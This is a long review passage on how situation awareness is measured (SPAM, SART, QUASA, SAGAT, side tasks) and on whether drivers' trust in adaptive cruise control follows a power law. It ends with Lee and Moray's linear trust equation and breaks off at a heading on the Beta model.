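Durso and colleagues' Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. Participants get a signal that a question is waiting and accept the question when they have time. The researchers treat the delay before accepting as a measure of workload. They then time the answer, assuming that someone who is aware of the situation will either know the answer or know where to find it.

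SPAM has a broader definition of awareness than SAGAT because it includes knowing where to look for information, which is good enough for many purposes. A driver who can't remember the set speed but finds it on the dashboard in half a second would fail a SAGAT question but do well on SPAM.

Knowing where to find information is not enough in an emergency, when there is no time to look. SPAM also can't measure awareness in those seconds, because a driver who is about to hit a stationary car won't accept a question. People can put off questions until they are less busy, so the answers may miss the moments when awareness was worst. In Endsley's meta-analysis, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found such an effect. SPAM detected an expected difference in awareness in only 64% of studies.

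After a failure, answer times become harder to interpret. Suppose a driver is asked, "Is ACC following a vehicle?" Before the near miss, the driver glances at the dashboard symbol and answers within a second. Afterwards, the driver also checks the road to confirm that the symbol is right, and takes two seconds. SPAM would count the slower answer as a loss of awareness, although the driver now has a better grasp of what is happening and is slower only because they trust the display less.

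### Rating one's own awareness

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990 for designers of aircrew systems, people judge their own awareness, usually after the task. In the short form, they rate three things from 1 to 7: the demands of the situation, the attention they had available (called supply) and their understanding. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

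SART is quick and doesn't interrupt anyone, so researchers can use it after an ordinary commute. Its main weakness is that people can't account for what they failed to notice. The driver who was certain that ACC was about to brake would have given a high rating for understanding.

The formula causes difficulties in studies of automation. If a driver rates all three at 5 when driving manually, the score is 5. If ACC lowers the demand to 2 and nothing else changes, the score rises to 8, although the driver understands the situation no better than before. After a failure, the score could fall because the driver finds the motorway more demanding, even if they now notice more.

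In a 2020 review, Endsley found that most comparisons of SART with SAGAT or SPAM showed no significant correlation. One study found that people with higher SART scores gave less accurate answers to questions about the situation but were more confident in them. SART seems to measure how aware people feel more than how aware they are. This is useful because people act on what they believe they know, but researchers need another method to check whether those beliefs are correct.

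### True or false, and how sure

McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, proposed measuring actual and felt awareness together. Participants read short statements about the situation, mark each true or false, and rate their confidence in each answer. The share of correct answers measures actual awareness, and average confidence measures felt awareness. If confidence is higher than accuracy, the person is overconfident.

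McGuinness used the method in a two-week military exercise in 2003, in which teams from five countries worked online on a fictional crisis. Every two hours, participants stopped to judge whether five statements were true or false, and 45 of them judged at least 100 statements each. All five teams got about 71% right. Team A correctly accepted 81% of the true statements, compared with an average of 68% for the other teams, but it also accepted 45% of the false ones, more than any other team. Its members were more inclined to answer "true", so their higher score on the true statements does not show that they were more aware of the situation.

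Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates this inclination from awareness. It needs two proportions. *H* is the share of true statements that a person accepts (the hit rate) and *F* is the share of false statements they accept (the false-alarm rate). Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

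where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. The criterion is 0 if they lean neither way, positive if they tend to reject statements and negative if they tend to accept them.

In this invented example, the motorway driver judges 20 true and 20 false statements in a simulator before the near miss, and 40 new ones during normal driving afterwards. The driver rates confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.

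| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False statements accepted | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.51 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +10 points | −15 points |

The driver's sensitivity has hardly changed, so they have lost little awareness. But they now need more evidence before accepting a statement, and have gone from overconfident to underconfident. This stricter criterion leads them to accept fewer statements, both true and false. Measuring awareness by hits alone would therefore overstate the loss, putting it at a quarter.

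Forty statements are too few to be sure of this for one person. By a standard approximation, the change in the criterion has a standard error of about 0.33, which gives p = 0.12, and the standard error for the change in sensitivity is twice as large. Before attributing the pattern to the near miss, a researcher would need to find it in a group of drivers and compare them with a group that experienced no failure.

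Being wary of statements is also different from driving carefully, because rejecting "The lane ahead is clear" is usually safe, but rejecting "There is a stationary car ahead" could be fatal. A stricter criterion may reflect mistrust of ACC, but drivers may also have started to doubt their own eyes or decided to answer "false" whenever they are unsure. Researchers could test these explanations by using separate sets of statements about what ACC is doing and about the traffic. If the criterion shifts only for the statements about ACC, mistrust of the system is a more likely explanation.

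### Writing the statements and scoring confidence

False statements are hard to write because adding "not" to a true one often makes it obvious that the new statement is false. McGuinness therefore had people who knew nothing about the exercise guess from the wording alone which statements were true, then changed any statements that contained accidental clues. Other reviewers checked that non-native English speakers would understand the statements and that each one mattered to the task.

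*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) describes how testing can reveal bad statements. A senior fire officer wrote 42 statements about a simulated factory fire, and 35 firefighters judged them. Only about 10% gave the supposedly correct answer to "There was only a small amount of storage", far below the 50% that guessing would produce. The firefighters probably had a different idea of what counts as a small amount. The researchers removed this statement, along with others that experts considered unimportant or disagreed about, leaving 31.

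In the version with the shorter name, QASA, Edgar and colleagues replace d′ and the usual measure of bias with A′ and B″. They do this because d′ is undefined if somebody accepts every true statement or rejects every false one, and because it performs poorly in small samples. Changing the measures makes little difference in the invented example. A′ falls only from 0.88 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while B″ rises from 0 to 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. With fewer than 20 statements, a few answers can have a large effect on either result, so the researchers treat 20 as the absolute minimum.

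Confidence ratings also need care. In the military exercise, participants chose from five options ranging from "very low" to "very high", which McGuinness converted to proportions. All five teams then appeared underconfident. Team A's converted ratings implied that it expected to get about 45% correct, 26 points below its actual accuracy. Since guessing gets about half of true/false statements right, the conversion probably exaggerated the underconfidence. Asking for a percentage from 50 to 100 avoids this, although McGuinness cites research in which people did better when choosing between high and low confidence.

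Average confidence can also match accuracy when drivers can't tell which of their answers are wrong. Suppose two drivers both get 80% of their answers right and have an average confidence of 80%. One reports 80% for every answer, while the other reports 87.5% for each correct answer and 50% for each wrong one. Only the second driver would know when to look again before acting, so researchers should compare confidence on right and wrong answers as well as the overall averages.

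### Feeling aware without being aware

Automation can make drivers feel more aware while they become slower to notice danger. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which participants covered about six kilometres in a driving simulator, with and without automation. They rated their awareness higher with automation but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both when there was some warning, such as another car's indicator, and when a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind a sign.

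George Nasser, who led the study, attributes this to drivers paying less attention as they hand over control and come to trust the car. That is plausible, but a longer reaction distance doesn't prove that drivers noticed the hazard later. A driver supervising an automated car may notice a pedestrian just as soon, but wait to see whether the car will brake or need a moment to move a foot to the pedal. Freezing the simulation just after the pedestrian appears and asking drivers what is ahead would help to distinguish slow recognition from a slow response.

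Drivers may have rated their awareness highly because they misjudged how much they were taking in, or because having less to do made them feel aware. Either way, a researcher who relied on self-ratings would have concluded that automation improved awareness.

The study compared automated with manual driving and doesn't show what happens to felt awareness after a failure. Two experiments by Edgar and colleagues come closer, although neither involved automation. In the first, 64 people learned by trial and error which abstract patterns belonged to a category. Halfway through the 104 trials, the researchers changed the rule without telling the participants. Something similar happened to the motorway driver, whose rule that ACC brakes for whatever is in front had always worked before.

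The analysis covers the 45 participants who had learned the original rule. When the rule changed, their accuracy dropped and they became more inclined to reject patterns. Their confidence also fell, but slightly later, so they might have seemed badly overconfident if asked immediately after the change but not if asked a little later. Participants received feedback after every trial, and without it the delay could be much longer.

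Some participants soon became more willing to accept patterns again and their awareness recovered, but those who stayed strict mostly didn't recover. Edgar and colleagues suggest that rejecting too much information may have kept them from working out the new rule. If so, a driver who responds to a failure by disbelieving everything ACC displays could find it harder to learn where the system works.

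The evidence for this is thin. After looking at the data, the researchers divided participants by their bias in the last 20 trials, and the difference in final awareness between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.049). People may also have stayed strict because they hadn't found the rule, rather than the other way round. In the second experiment, participants looked for supposed threats in street scenes, and the rule again changed halfway through. The difference in final awareness was not significant (p = 0.29), and confidence stayed fairly constant while awareness changed. The researchers think that people who had their own ideas about what a terrorist looks like may have taken less notice of the feedback.

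### Awareness and the first automation failure

Low situation awareness when automation fails can make the consequences worse. Sethumadhavan studied this in simulated air traffic control, first in a dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, and then in a 2011 paper, *Effects of First Automation Failure on Situation Awareness and Performance*.

In the dissertation, 72 participants worked with one of four kinds of automation. The simplest helped them gather information, while the others analysed the information, chose an action or carried it out. Sethumadhavan assessed awareness by how well participants kept track of details such as each aircraft's altitude and destination. When the automation was unreliable, people using the three more advanced kinds took significantly longer to detect upcoming collisions than those using the simplest. Lower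 awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for the delay.

This supports the idea that people lose track of a task when automation does more of it for them. It is weaker evidence that the loss of awareness caused the slow detection, because Sethumadhavan assigned people to kinds of automation, not to levels of awareness. How much the automation does is also not enough to predict how well people will notice its failures. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues described earlier, people missed a failure more often when the automation only highlighted conflicts than when it resolved them.

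Situation awareness before the failure matters in a study of learned mistrust because it can affect how bad the failure is. A driver who sees the stationary car early and brakes gently has a milder experience than one who stops a metre short of it. If the second driver loses more trust, researchers can't tell whether higher initial trust, lower awareness or a worse fright caused the loss unless they measured all three.

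### What drivers do with a side task

In his thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato tracked awareness in the three-description experiment without stopping to ask questions. He gave drivers a continuous visual side task, the Surrogate Reference Task, in which they search a display for an object that differs from the rest, and recorded how often they completed it. He reasoned that drivers who are aware of the situation will do less of the side task when they expect trouble.

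Drivers with the correct description cut back on the task in situations where ACC might reach its limits. Those with the idealised description did so only after ACC had failed. For drivers with the over-critical description, the warnings about problems that never happened had already lost much of their effect by the second drive.

How much drivers do of the side task clearly depends on something they know. That could be several things, but it doesn't seem to be trust in ACC as a whole. Trust rose in the correctly informed group even though these drivers cut back on the side task in risky situations, while in the idealised group, trust kept falling as drivers learned when to cut back. If the side task simply measured trust, the idealised group should have cut back in all situations.

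Beggiato interprets the changes as changes in awareness, which fits better because they were specific to certain situations. But a driver can be aware of a risk and still carry on with the task, because they're confident of braking in time or want to do well. Another may stop the task at every bend out of caution, without knowing what ACC will do. The task therefore measures how people act on what they expect, which depends on both awareness and caution.

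Beggiato describes the fading of the warnings as reduced situation awareness, but the drivers had stopped preparing for problems that didn't exist in the simulator. The side task alone can't show whether drivers have done this or forgotten a real but rare limitation.

Workload also affects the side task. In 2016, de Winter and Stanton reported an experiment in which participants did a side task while driving manually and with different kinds of unreliable automation. With automation, participants generally did better on the side task and reported less effort, but they often failed to react when the automation failed at low speed. A driver who does a lot of the side task may therefore have attention to spare, or may be neglecting the road. Researchers can get a clearer answer by including a manual drive on the same route, to see how much people cut back on the side task just because the traffic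 is difficult.

### Tracking mistrust over later drives

None of these methods can identify learned mistrust without a trust rating, since people can be highly aware whether they trust a system or not. Combined with repeated ratings, however, they can help to explain why trust has stayed low and whether that is a problem. The researcher would take the first measurements before the failure and repeat them over several later drives. Some possible results are:

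| Trust in ACC weeks later | Answers to SAGAT questions | Side task with ACC on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still lower | More accurate than before the failure | Less only when approaching stationary vehicles | The driver has learned the limit and supervises ACC better |
| Still lower | About as accurate as before | Less everywhere, even in slow queues | General mistrust, probably too much |
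| Back to its old level | More accurate at first, then as before | As much as before, everywhere | The lesson has worn off |

SAGAT suits the simulator sessions in such a study because it can show whether drivers have started to look more carefully, understand ACC better, or both. QUASA can help show whether they have lost awareness or only become reluctant to commit themselves. Its confidence ratings shouldn't be used to measure trust in ACC, since a driver who loses confidence in their own judgement may rely on the system more. SPAM is a poor choice if drivers have begun to double-check the displays. SART can't show whether awareness has improved, but it may be worth including to find out whether drivers think it has.

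The side task comes closest to showing how mistrust affects behaviour, because researchers can compare situations where ACC works with those where it doesn't. But the side task can only measure this while ACC is on. If the most mistrustful drivers have stopped using ACC, the average for the remaining drivers will make the group's trust seem to have recovered. Researchers therefore need to record how often each driver uses ACC, and ask those who have stopped what they now expect it to do.

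## Testing whether trust follows a power law

Several drives after the near miss, the motorway driver's trust in ACC may have returned to its earlier level, but without the near miss it might have been higher. To estimate how much higher, researchers need a curve that describes how trust grows in ordinary use. The usual candidate is the power law of practice, or power law of learning, in which each use adds less trust than the one before.

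### From task times to trust ratings

The power law comes from research on how people get faster at a task. In 1926, G. S. Snoddy studied people tracing a figure they could see only in a mirror, and claimed that their improvement followed a power curve. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks that ranged from motor skills to problem solving. When they averaged the data over participants, a power curve fitted better than an exponential one in all 15. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), this regularity was so strong that psychologists came to treat the power curve as a law of behaviour.

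For the time a task takes on the *n*th attempt, the curve is

time = A + B × n^(−c)

Here A is the time people approach after long practice, B is how much longer the first attempt takes, and c sets how quickly the difference shrinks. Trust in a working system rises instead of falling, so researchers turn the curve upside down:

T(n) = A − B × n^(−c)

- T(n) is the trust rating after the *n*th use.
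- A is the ceiling that trust approaches, which may be lower than the top of the rating scale.
- B is the distance between the first rating and the ceiling, since T(1) = A − B.
- c is the learning rate. The larger it is, the more of the rise happens in the first few uses.

If A is 6, B is 2 and c is 1, trust is 4 after the first use and 5 after the second, then gradually approaches 6. On logarithmic axes, the remaining distance to the ceiling falls in a straight line with slope −c. This gives a quick check for a power curve, but only if A is right. Someone who assumed a ceiling of 7 in this example would see a bent line and might wrongly reject the power law.

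The formula has no value for a rating taken before first use, because n^(−c) is infinite when n is 0. That rating shows what people expected, so omitting it would weaken a study of overestimated capability. One solution is to replace n with n + E, where E stands for earlier experience, but E must then be estimated too.

It isn't obvious that an attitude should follow a law about speed. Newell and Rosenbloom's explanation involves several learning processes, of which the fast ones finish early and leave only the slow ones to produce later gains. That could apply to trust, but a simpler route leads from the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues used for estimates of reliability. Somebody who starts with an estimate p, worth S observations, and then sees n successes in a row should arrive at

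1 − S(1 − p)/(S + n)

This is a power curve with c = 1 and E = S. It describes a person who gives every experience the same weight. If each success instead closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to full trust, the person's trust follows an exponential curve.

The two kinds of people would differ most after a failure. Suppose both have seen 100 successes. For somebody who weights every experience equally and started with an estimate of 95% worth 10 observations, one failure lowers the estimate by about 1 percentage point. For somebody who moves a fifth of the way towards each new experience, it lowers the estimate by about 20 points. The spacecraft students look more like the second kind, because a long record of correct diagnoses did little to keep their trust from falling.

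### Ten drives on the same route

The main evidence that trust follows the power law comes from *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015). Fifteen drivers who had never used ACC read the owner's manual, then drove a test car with ACC ten times on the same route within two months. The researchers wanted to describe the learning process mathematically and find out when it settled.

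They report that trust, acceptance and learning to use the system all followed the power law. All three levelled off at a fairly high level after the fifth drive (185 km and 3.5 hours of driving in total) and did not decline over the remaining drives.

The abstract gives no fitted equation, measure of fit or comparison with other curves. "Follows the power law" could therefore mean that the power curve fitted better than the alternatives, or only that it fitted well. Many curves that rise quickly and then flatten would also fit well.

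Later researchers have cited the study as showing that acceptance levelled off at the second drive and trust at the fifth. This is consistent with the abstract, since acceptance that had settled by the second drive would still be settled after the fifth. If so, everything had levelled off by the fifth drive, but it would be wrong to quote that drive as the point at which acceptance did.

Other studies found that learning took much longer. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) describes a month-long field study by Weinberger and colleagues in which most drivers said they became comfortable with ACC after about two weeks or 2,800 km. That is 15 times the distance Beggiato's drivers covered before their trust settled. Both figures may be right for their own conditions, but neither is a general estimate of how long a driver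 needs. The studies measured different things, comfort and trust, and people driving wherever they like meet more varied traffic than people repeating one route.

The on-road study involved about 370 km and seven hours of driving. *Systemizing Long-Term Research* (Mbelekani and Bengler, 2023) describes Martens and Jenssen's account of how drivers adapt, in which the first encounter lasts one to six hours and the phase in which trust develops lasts one to six months. Mbelekani and Bengler also warn of a novelty effect, in which people respond unusually well to any new technology, and cite an estimate that it takes at least two months to fade to a minimal level. Beggiato's drivers finished within two months, so their seemingly stable level of trust could include some enthusiasm that would have worn off later.

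### Skill, unreliable ACC and breaks between drives

Findings about skill often appear alongside findings about trust, as if they supported the same law. In *Learning to use automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) had 55 people in a simulator switch repeatedly between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 automation. They measured skill through reaction times, errors and an experimenter's rating of each person's performance. These measures followed the power law, except in transitions to manual driving and in error rates for Level 3.

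All of this evidence concerns skill. Forster and colleagues also asked people how much they liked the displays and controls, and after the first block of practice their answers no longer predicted their performance. If liking a system can stop predicting skill with it so soon, a power curve in one is little evidence of a power curve in the other. Even skill with ACC may not follow a single curve. *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads* (2015) found that drivers can take different lengths of time to master different functions, depending on the type of road.

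Kazi, Stanton and colleagues (2007) measured trust in *Designer Driving*, and their results don't look much like a power curve. Fifteen students with no experience of cruise control read and heard an explanation of adaptive cruise control (ACC), then used it in a simulator for five minutes a day on ten days. For one group it always worked, for another it failed on five randomly chosen days, and for the third it failed every day. When it failed, the car suddenly accelerated once it exceeded 50 mph. After each day's driving, the students rated ten aspects of trust from 1 to 5.

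In the group with reliable ACC, trust stayed moderate for the first few days, rose around days 4 to 6 and was steady from day 7. Ratings on days 1 to 4 differed significantly from those on days 5 to 10. A power curve rises most between the first and second use, but these students' trust hardly rose then. Kazi and colleagues didn't fit a curve, but they tentatively describe the rise as a step.

However, the ten five-minute sessions lasted only 50 minutes in total, slightly longer than one of Beggiato's drives. A rise in trust that takes a week of these sessions could happen within one ordinary commute, and a researcher who asked for one rating per commute would see it as an immediate jump. The shape of a trust curve depends on whether *n* counts minutes, drives or encounters with other cars, so researchers should choose the unit before fitting a curve.

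The other two groups' trust stayed near moderate throughout, even when ACC failed every day. The only significant difference among the three groups was on day 7, between the always-reliable and never-reliable systems. With groups this small, the study could have missed real effects, but under a power law we would not expect trust to stay flat.

In 2024, researchers in Munich ran two simulator studies of partial automation in city traffic, with 45 people in all. Each person completed five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart, and rated their trust before and after each one. In the first study, the system worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive, when it failed to react to a barricade. The second study added five system limits per drive, each announced by a request to take over.

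Trust rose slightly during drives and fell slightly during the breaks between them. Both changes got smaller over time, apart from a drop after the final failure. A study with one rating per drive would miss the falls between drives and record only a smooth rise. The effect of repeated driving was small. In the first study, the overall change from drive to drive was not significant (p = 0.21), although the final failure will have lowered the last rating.

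People who had experienced the announced limits trusted the system less. They also reacted sooner to the barricade (p = 0.039), and one of 23 hit it, compared with two of 22 in the first study. The two studies took place months apart and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so part of the difference could be due to who took part. Because the unannounced failure came on the last drive, the researchers could not show how trust developed afterwards.

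| Study | What the ratings or measurements concern | Pattern | Did the researchers report a power law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beggiato and colleagues | Trust, acceptance and learning to use ACC | Early rise, level after the fifth drive | Yes, for all three |
| Forster and colleagues | Skill in switching between levels of automation | Early improvement, then stable | Yes, for most measures |
| Kazi and colleagues | Trust | A late step with reliable ACC, otherwise roughly flat | No |
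| Munich simulator studies | Trust and monitoring of the road | Small rises during drives, small falls between them | No |

Only one of these four studies therefore supports a power law of trust, and it had 15 participants.

### Two curves on a seven-point scale

To see how much 15 people can tell us, suppose that trust on a scale from 1 to 7 follows the power curve 6 − 2/n. A rival theory predicts the exponential curve 6 − 2 × 0.5^(n−1). Both start at 4, approach 6 and agree exactly after the second use:

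| Use | Power curve | Exponential curve | Difference | Exponential curve fitted to the power curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.03 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 5.60 | 5.88 | 0.28 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 5.80 | 6.00 | 0.20 | 5.74 |

The exponential curve closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling with every use. The power curve closes half of it between the first and second uses, a third between the second and third, and only a tenth between the ninth and tenth. This share, which psychologists call the relative learning rate, is constant for an exponential curve and keeps falling for a power curve. *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess ratings, gives an example of a constant rate. A player starts at 1000 points and each year gains 20% of the remaining distance to a final rating of 1500, which is 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second.

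If people's trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 15 ratings has a standard error of 1/√15, or 0.26. The two curves differ most at the fifth use, by 0.28. They are therefore at most about one standard error apart on any one drive, and chance could easily make either seem to fit better.

Ten drives with the same people provide more information than one, because stable differences in how trusting the drivers are largely cancel out. If the remaining variation from drive to drive has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each average is 0.13, and it would be easy to tell these two particular curves apart over ten drives.

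But researchers have to estimate the starting level, the ceiling and the rate from the ratings, and adjusting all three can bring the wrong curve very close to the right one. The last column of the table shows an exponential curve with a ceiling of 5.74 instead of 6 and a slightly faster rate. It stays within 0.08 points of the power curve at all ten uses. By a rough calculation, data from 15 drivers would favour the correct curve about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reaching 95% would take about 140 drivers.

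Following the drivers for longer may take fewer resources. By the 30th use, the power curve reaches 5.93, while the exponential curve fitted to the first ten uses is still at 5.74. A researcher could fit both curves to the early drives, record each one's prediction for the 30th, and then see which is closer to the actual rating. This is a harder test than comparing how well the curves fit ratings the researcher has already seen.

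Small samples also make trust seem to level off earlier. A power curve never becomes completely flat. In this example it rises by 0.2 points between the fifth and tenth drives, but with 15 drivers the standard error of that change is 0.18, so most studies of this size would find no significant rise and report that trust had stabilised after the fifth drive. With 150 drivers, the same trust would appear to stabilise later.

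### Averages that no driver follows

Newell and Rosenbloom fitted curves to averages, and averaging can produce a power curve from people who don't have one. In this invented example, two drivers both start at 4 and approach 6 exponentially. The first closes 80% of the remaining gap with each use and the second only 20%:

| Use | Fast driver | Slow driver | Average | 6 − 2/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
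| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 4.40 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.92 | 4.72 | 5.32 | 5.33 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 5.18 | 5.59 | 5.60 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 5.73 | 5.87 | 5.80 |

The average stays within 0.07 points of the power curve throughout, although both drivers are far from it most of the time. Both contribute to the early rise, but after the third use nearly all the improvement comes from the slow driver. The average therefore closes a smaller share of the remaining gap with each use, as a power curve does.

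Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort showed in 2000 that this problem occurs in real data. They went back to experiments on skill and fitted curves to each person separately. According to a summary in *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, they analysed data from 475 people, and an exponential curve fitted better than a power curve in more than 80% of individual cases. They proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law.

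*Snoddy (1926) revisited* reports a similar result for Snoddy's own task, mirror tracing. Sixteen adults practised it on five consecutive days and again a week and a month later, and an exponential curve fitted the individual data best. The problem also extends beyond skill, to the study of forgetting, which concerned the sense of balance. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the power curve's typical error was 31% larger than the exponential's. When they fitted one curve to all 921 data points together, the difference was negligible.

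Averaging also makes any curve look more convincing. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy* timed 137 children on 20 similar puzzles and excluded 12 whose times did not fit a power curve well. The curve explained a median of 68% of the variation when fitted to each remaining child's times, but 95% when fitted to the group's median times. A figure this high mostly shows that averaging has removed the noise, and an exponential curve might have fitted almost as well.

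Averaging probably distorts trust ratings more than task times, because people start with such different levels of trust. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes some participants who began sceptical and gained trust gradually, while those who reported good experience with advanced vehicle automation started at an average rating of 88.6. Anyone who starts that high has little room to rise. Averaging the two groups would produce a moderate, steady climb that describes neither.

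There are several ways to check whether a power curve belongs to individuals or only to their average:

- Fit both curves to each driver's ratings and count how often each one wins. With only ten ratings per driver and three numbers to estimate, many of these fits will be unstable.
- Use a hierarchical model, which gives each driver their own curve but assumes that the drivers resemble one another to some degree. Drivers with erratic ratings then borrow information from the rest, without the distortion that averaging causes.
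- Simulate drivers who all follow exponential curves, with as much variety as the real ones, and average them. If a power curve wins on the simulated average, its victory on the real average proves nothing.

Evans and colleagues used hierarchical models to reanalyse data from 17 experiments in Heathcote's study and from one later data set. They also addressed a possible objection to the original result, that an exponential curve with an adjustable ceiling may be more flexible than a power curve and so could fit better without being closer to the truth. To do this, they compared the curves by how well each should predict data it had not been fitted to. A third curve, a delayed exponential, did best in a clear majority of the tasks.

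### Delays, ceilings and drivers who drop out

The delayed exponential allows for a slow start. Adapted to trust, it is

T(n) = A − B × (τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rn))

where r is the learning rate and τ (tau) is the delay. If τ is 0, this is an ordinary exponential curve. If τ is large, trust hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and finally levels off, in an S shape. This is roughly what happened in Kazi and colleagues' reliable group. A driver might need several uneventful drives before concluding that ACC can be trusted at all, and neither a power curve nor a plain exponential one can show that.

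Individual learning may not be smooth either. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 learning curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several power curves joined end to end described individuals better than a single curve, even after allowing for the extra complexity. Performance usually dipped briefly at the joins and then rose higher than before, perhaps because people had switched to a new strategy. If trust had similar dips, a researcher could mistake one for the effect of a failure, and ten ratings per driver are far too few to tell the two apart.

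Rating scales pose a problem that task times don't, because nobody can give more than 7 out of 7. Suppose a driver's trust is 5 after the first drive and grows by half a point with every drive after that. The rating reaches 7 after the fifth drive and stays there, even though trust keeps growing in a straight line, possibly well beyond what the system warrants. If different drivers reach the top at different times, their average rating will bend smoothly and look like diminishing returns.

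A ceiling effect is possible in the on-road study because trust there settled at a fairly high level. Researchers can check for one by reporting how many people gave the highest rating on each drive. They can also ask about more demanding situations, such as heavy rain or a car cutting in, where even trusting drivers are less likely to give the highest rating.

Drivers who drop out can also distort an average. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, pupils' accuracy rose from 66% on their first attempt at a musical pitch to 73% on their 30th, but fewer pupils contributed to the later figures, and those who kept practising may have been better. The researchers therefore recalculated the curve using only the 12% of cases with at least 30 attempts. The same check would suit a study of ACC, where the most mistrustful drivers may be the first to drop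 out.

A fair test would compare the power curve with at least an exponential, a delayed exponential, a single step, and a straight line that levels off at the top of the scale. It is best to choose these curves before seeing the ratings, because with enough candidates and no penalty for complexity, some curve will always fit well.

### Users who knew the limits beforehand

In *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato writes that trust follows a power law when users have comprehensive information about the system's limitations in advance. All 15 drivers in the on-road study had read the manual, so even if their trust did follow a power curve, the result may not apply to people who have read nothing, as is the case for many drivers when they first use these systems. Someone who reads only that "trust in ACC follows a learning curve" could easily apply it to them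 anyway.

The on-road study had no group without the manual, so it can't show that the manual made the difference. The evidence for the condition is a comparison with the three-description experiment, in which trust fell among people given the idealised description. But that experiment used a simulator and only three drives. A direct test would randomly give new ACC users either the full manual or an idealised description, then have them all do the same ten drives on the road.

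If B and c are positive, T(n) = A − B × n^(−c) can only rise, so it can't describe the group given the idealised description. If B is negative, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens towards a floor. That might fit people who lose their illusions quickly, but three ratings are too few to test it, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall by smaller and smaller amounts.

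Students in Kazi and colleagues' never-reliable group don't fit either version. The explanation they received did not prepare them for sudden acceleration, yet their trust neither rose nor fell. They had never driven with working ACC and first rated their trust after it had failed, so any fall may have come before the first measurement. The motorway driver, by contrast, had months of good experience before one bad event. To describe trust that rises, falls and perhaps rises again, a model must give successes and failures separate effects.

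## Modelling trust that falls and recovers

Models that give successes and failures separate effects usually build in three properties of trust, which Yang and colleagues name as follows:

- Continuity means that trust after each use depends on trust before it.
- Negativity bias means that a failure changes trust more than a success does.
- Stabilisation means that trust settles as a person keeps using the same system.

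In the 40-trial experiment, failures lowered trust roughly three times as much as successes raised it, but much of this difference could arise without negativity bias. Participants' trust was mostly above the middle of the scale, which left more room to fall than to rise. At those levels, even someone who estimates reliability by counting successes and failures equally would lower their trust more after a failure than they would raise it after a success. The ratio is T/(1 − T), where T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, so at 0.75 a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. To test for negativity bias, researchers need a model that separates the weight of a failure from the level of trust at the time.

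### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray fitted an early and influential model to ratings from 60 trials with the simulated pasteurisation plant. Its coefficients appear in a US Air Force report by Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*:

T(t) = 0.570 × T(t−1) − 0.740 × F(t) + 0.296 × F(t−1) + 0.062 × P(t) − 0.013 × P(t−1)

- T(t) is trust on trial t, from 1 to 10.
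- F(t) is the size of the fault. It is 0 without a fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% in carrying out the operator's settings.
- P(t) is performance as a percentage of the best possible.

The full model also has a term for random disturbances. Trust on each trial includes 57% of the trust from the previous trial, and the positive coefficient for the previous fault offsets part of the loss on the next trial.

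Suppose performance stays at 80%, at which trust settles at 9.1. If the largest fault occurs on a single trial, trust falls to 6.2, then returns to 8.6, 8.8 and 8.9 on the next three trials. If the fault continues, trust sinks to about 5.0. (A real fault would probably reduce performance as well and so lower trust further.)

The 60.9% to 86.5% of variance that Lee reported concerns operators' use of the controllers, not the trust that this equation predicts.

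The equation goes back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, adding an earlier trial did not improve the fit. Its other limits come from being linear. A fault lowers trust by the same 3 points on trial 500 as on trial 5, so experience does not reduce the drop. At 100% performance, trust settles at 11.4, which is off the scale. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) add that nobody has explained why trust should be a linear combination of these terms, and that the equation needs measures of performance and faults which other systems may not have.

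### The Beta model

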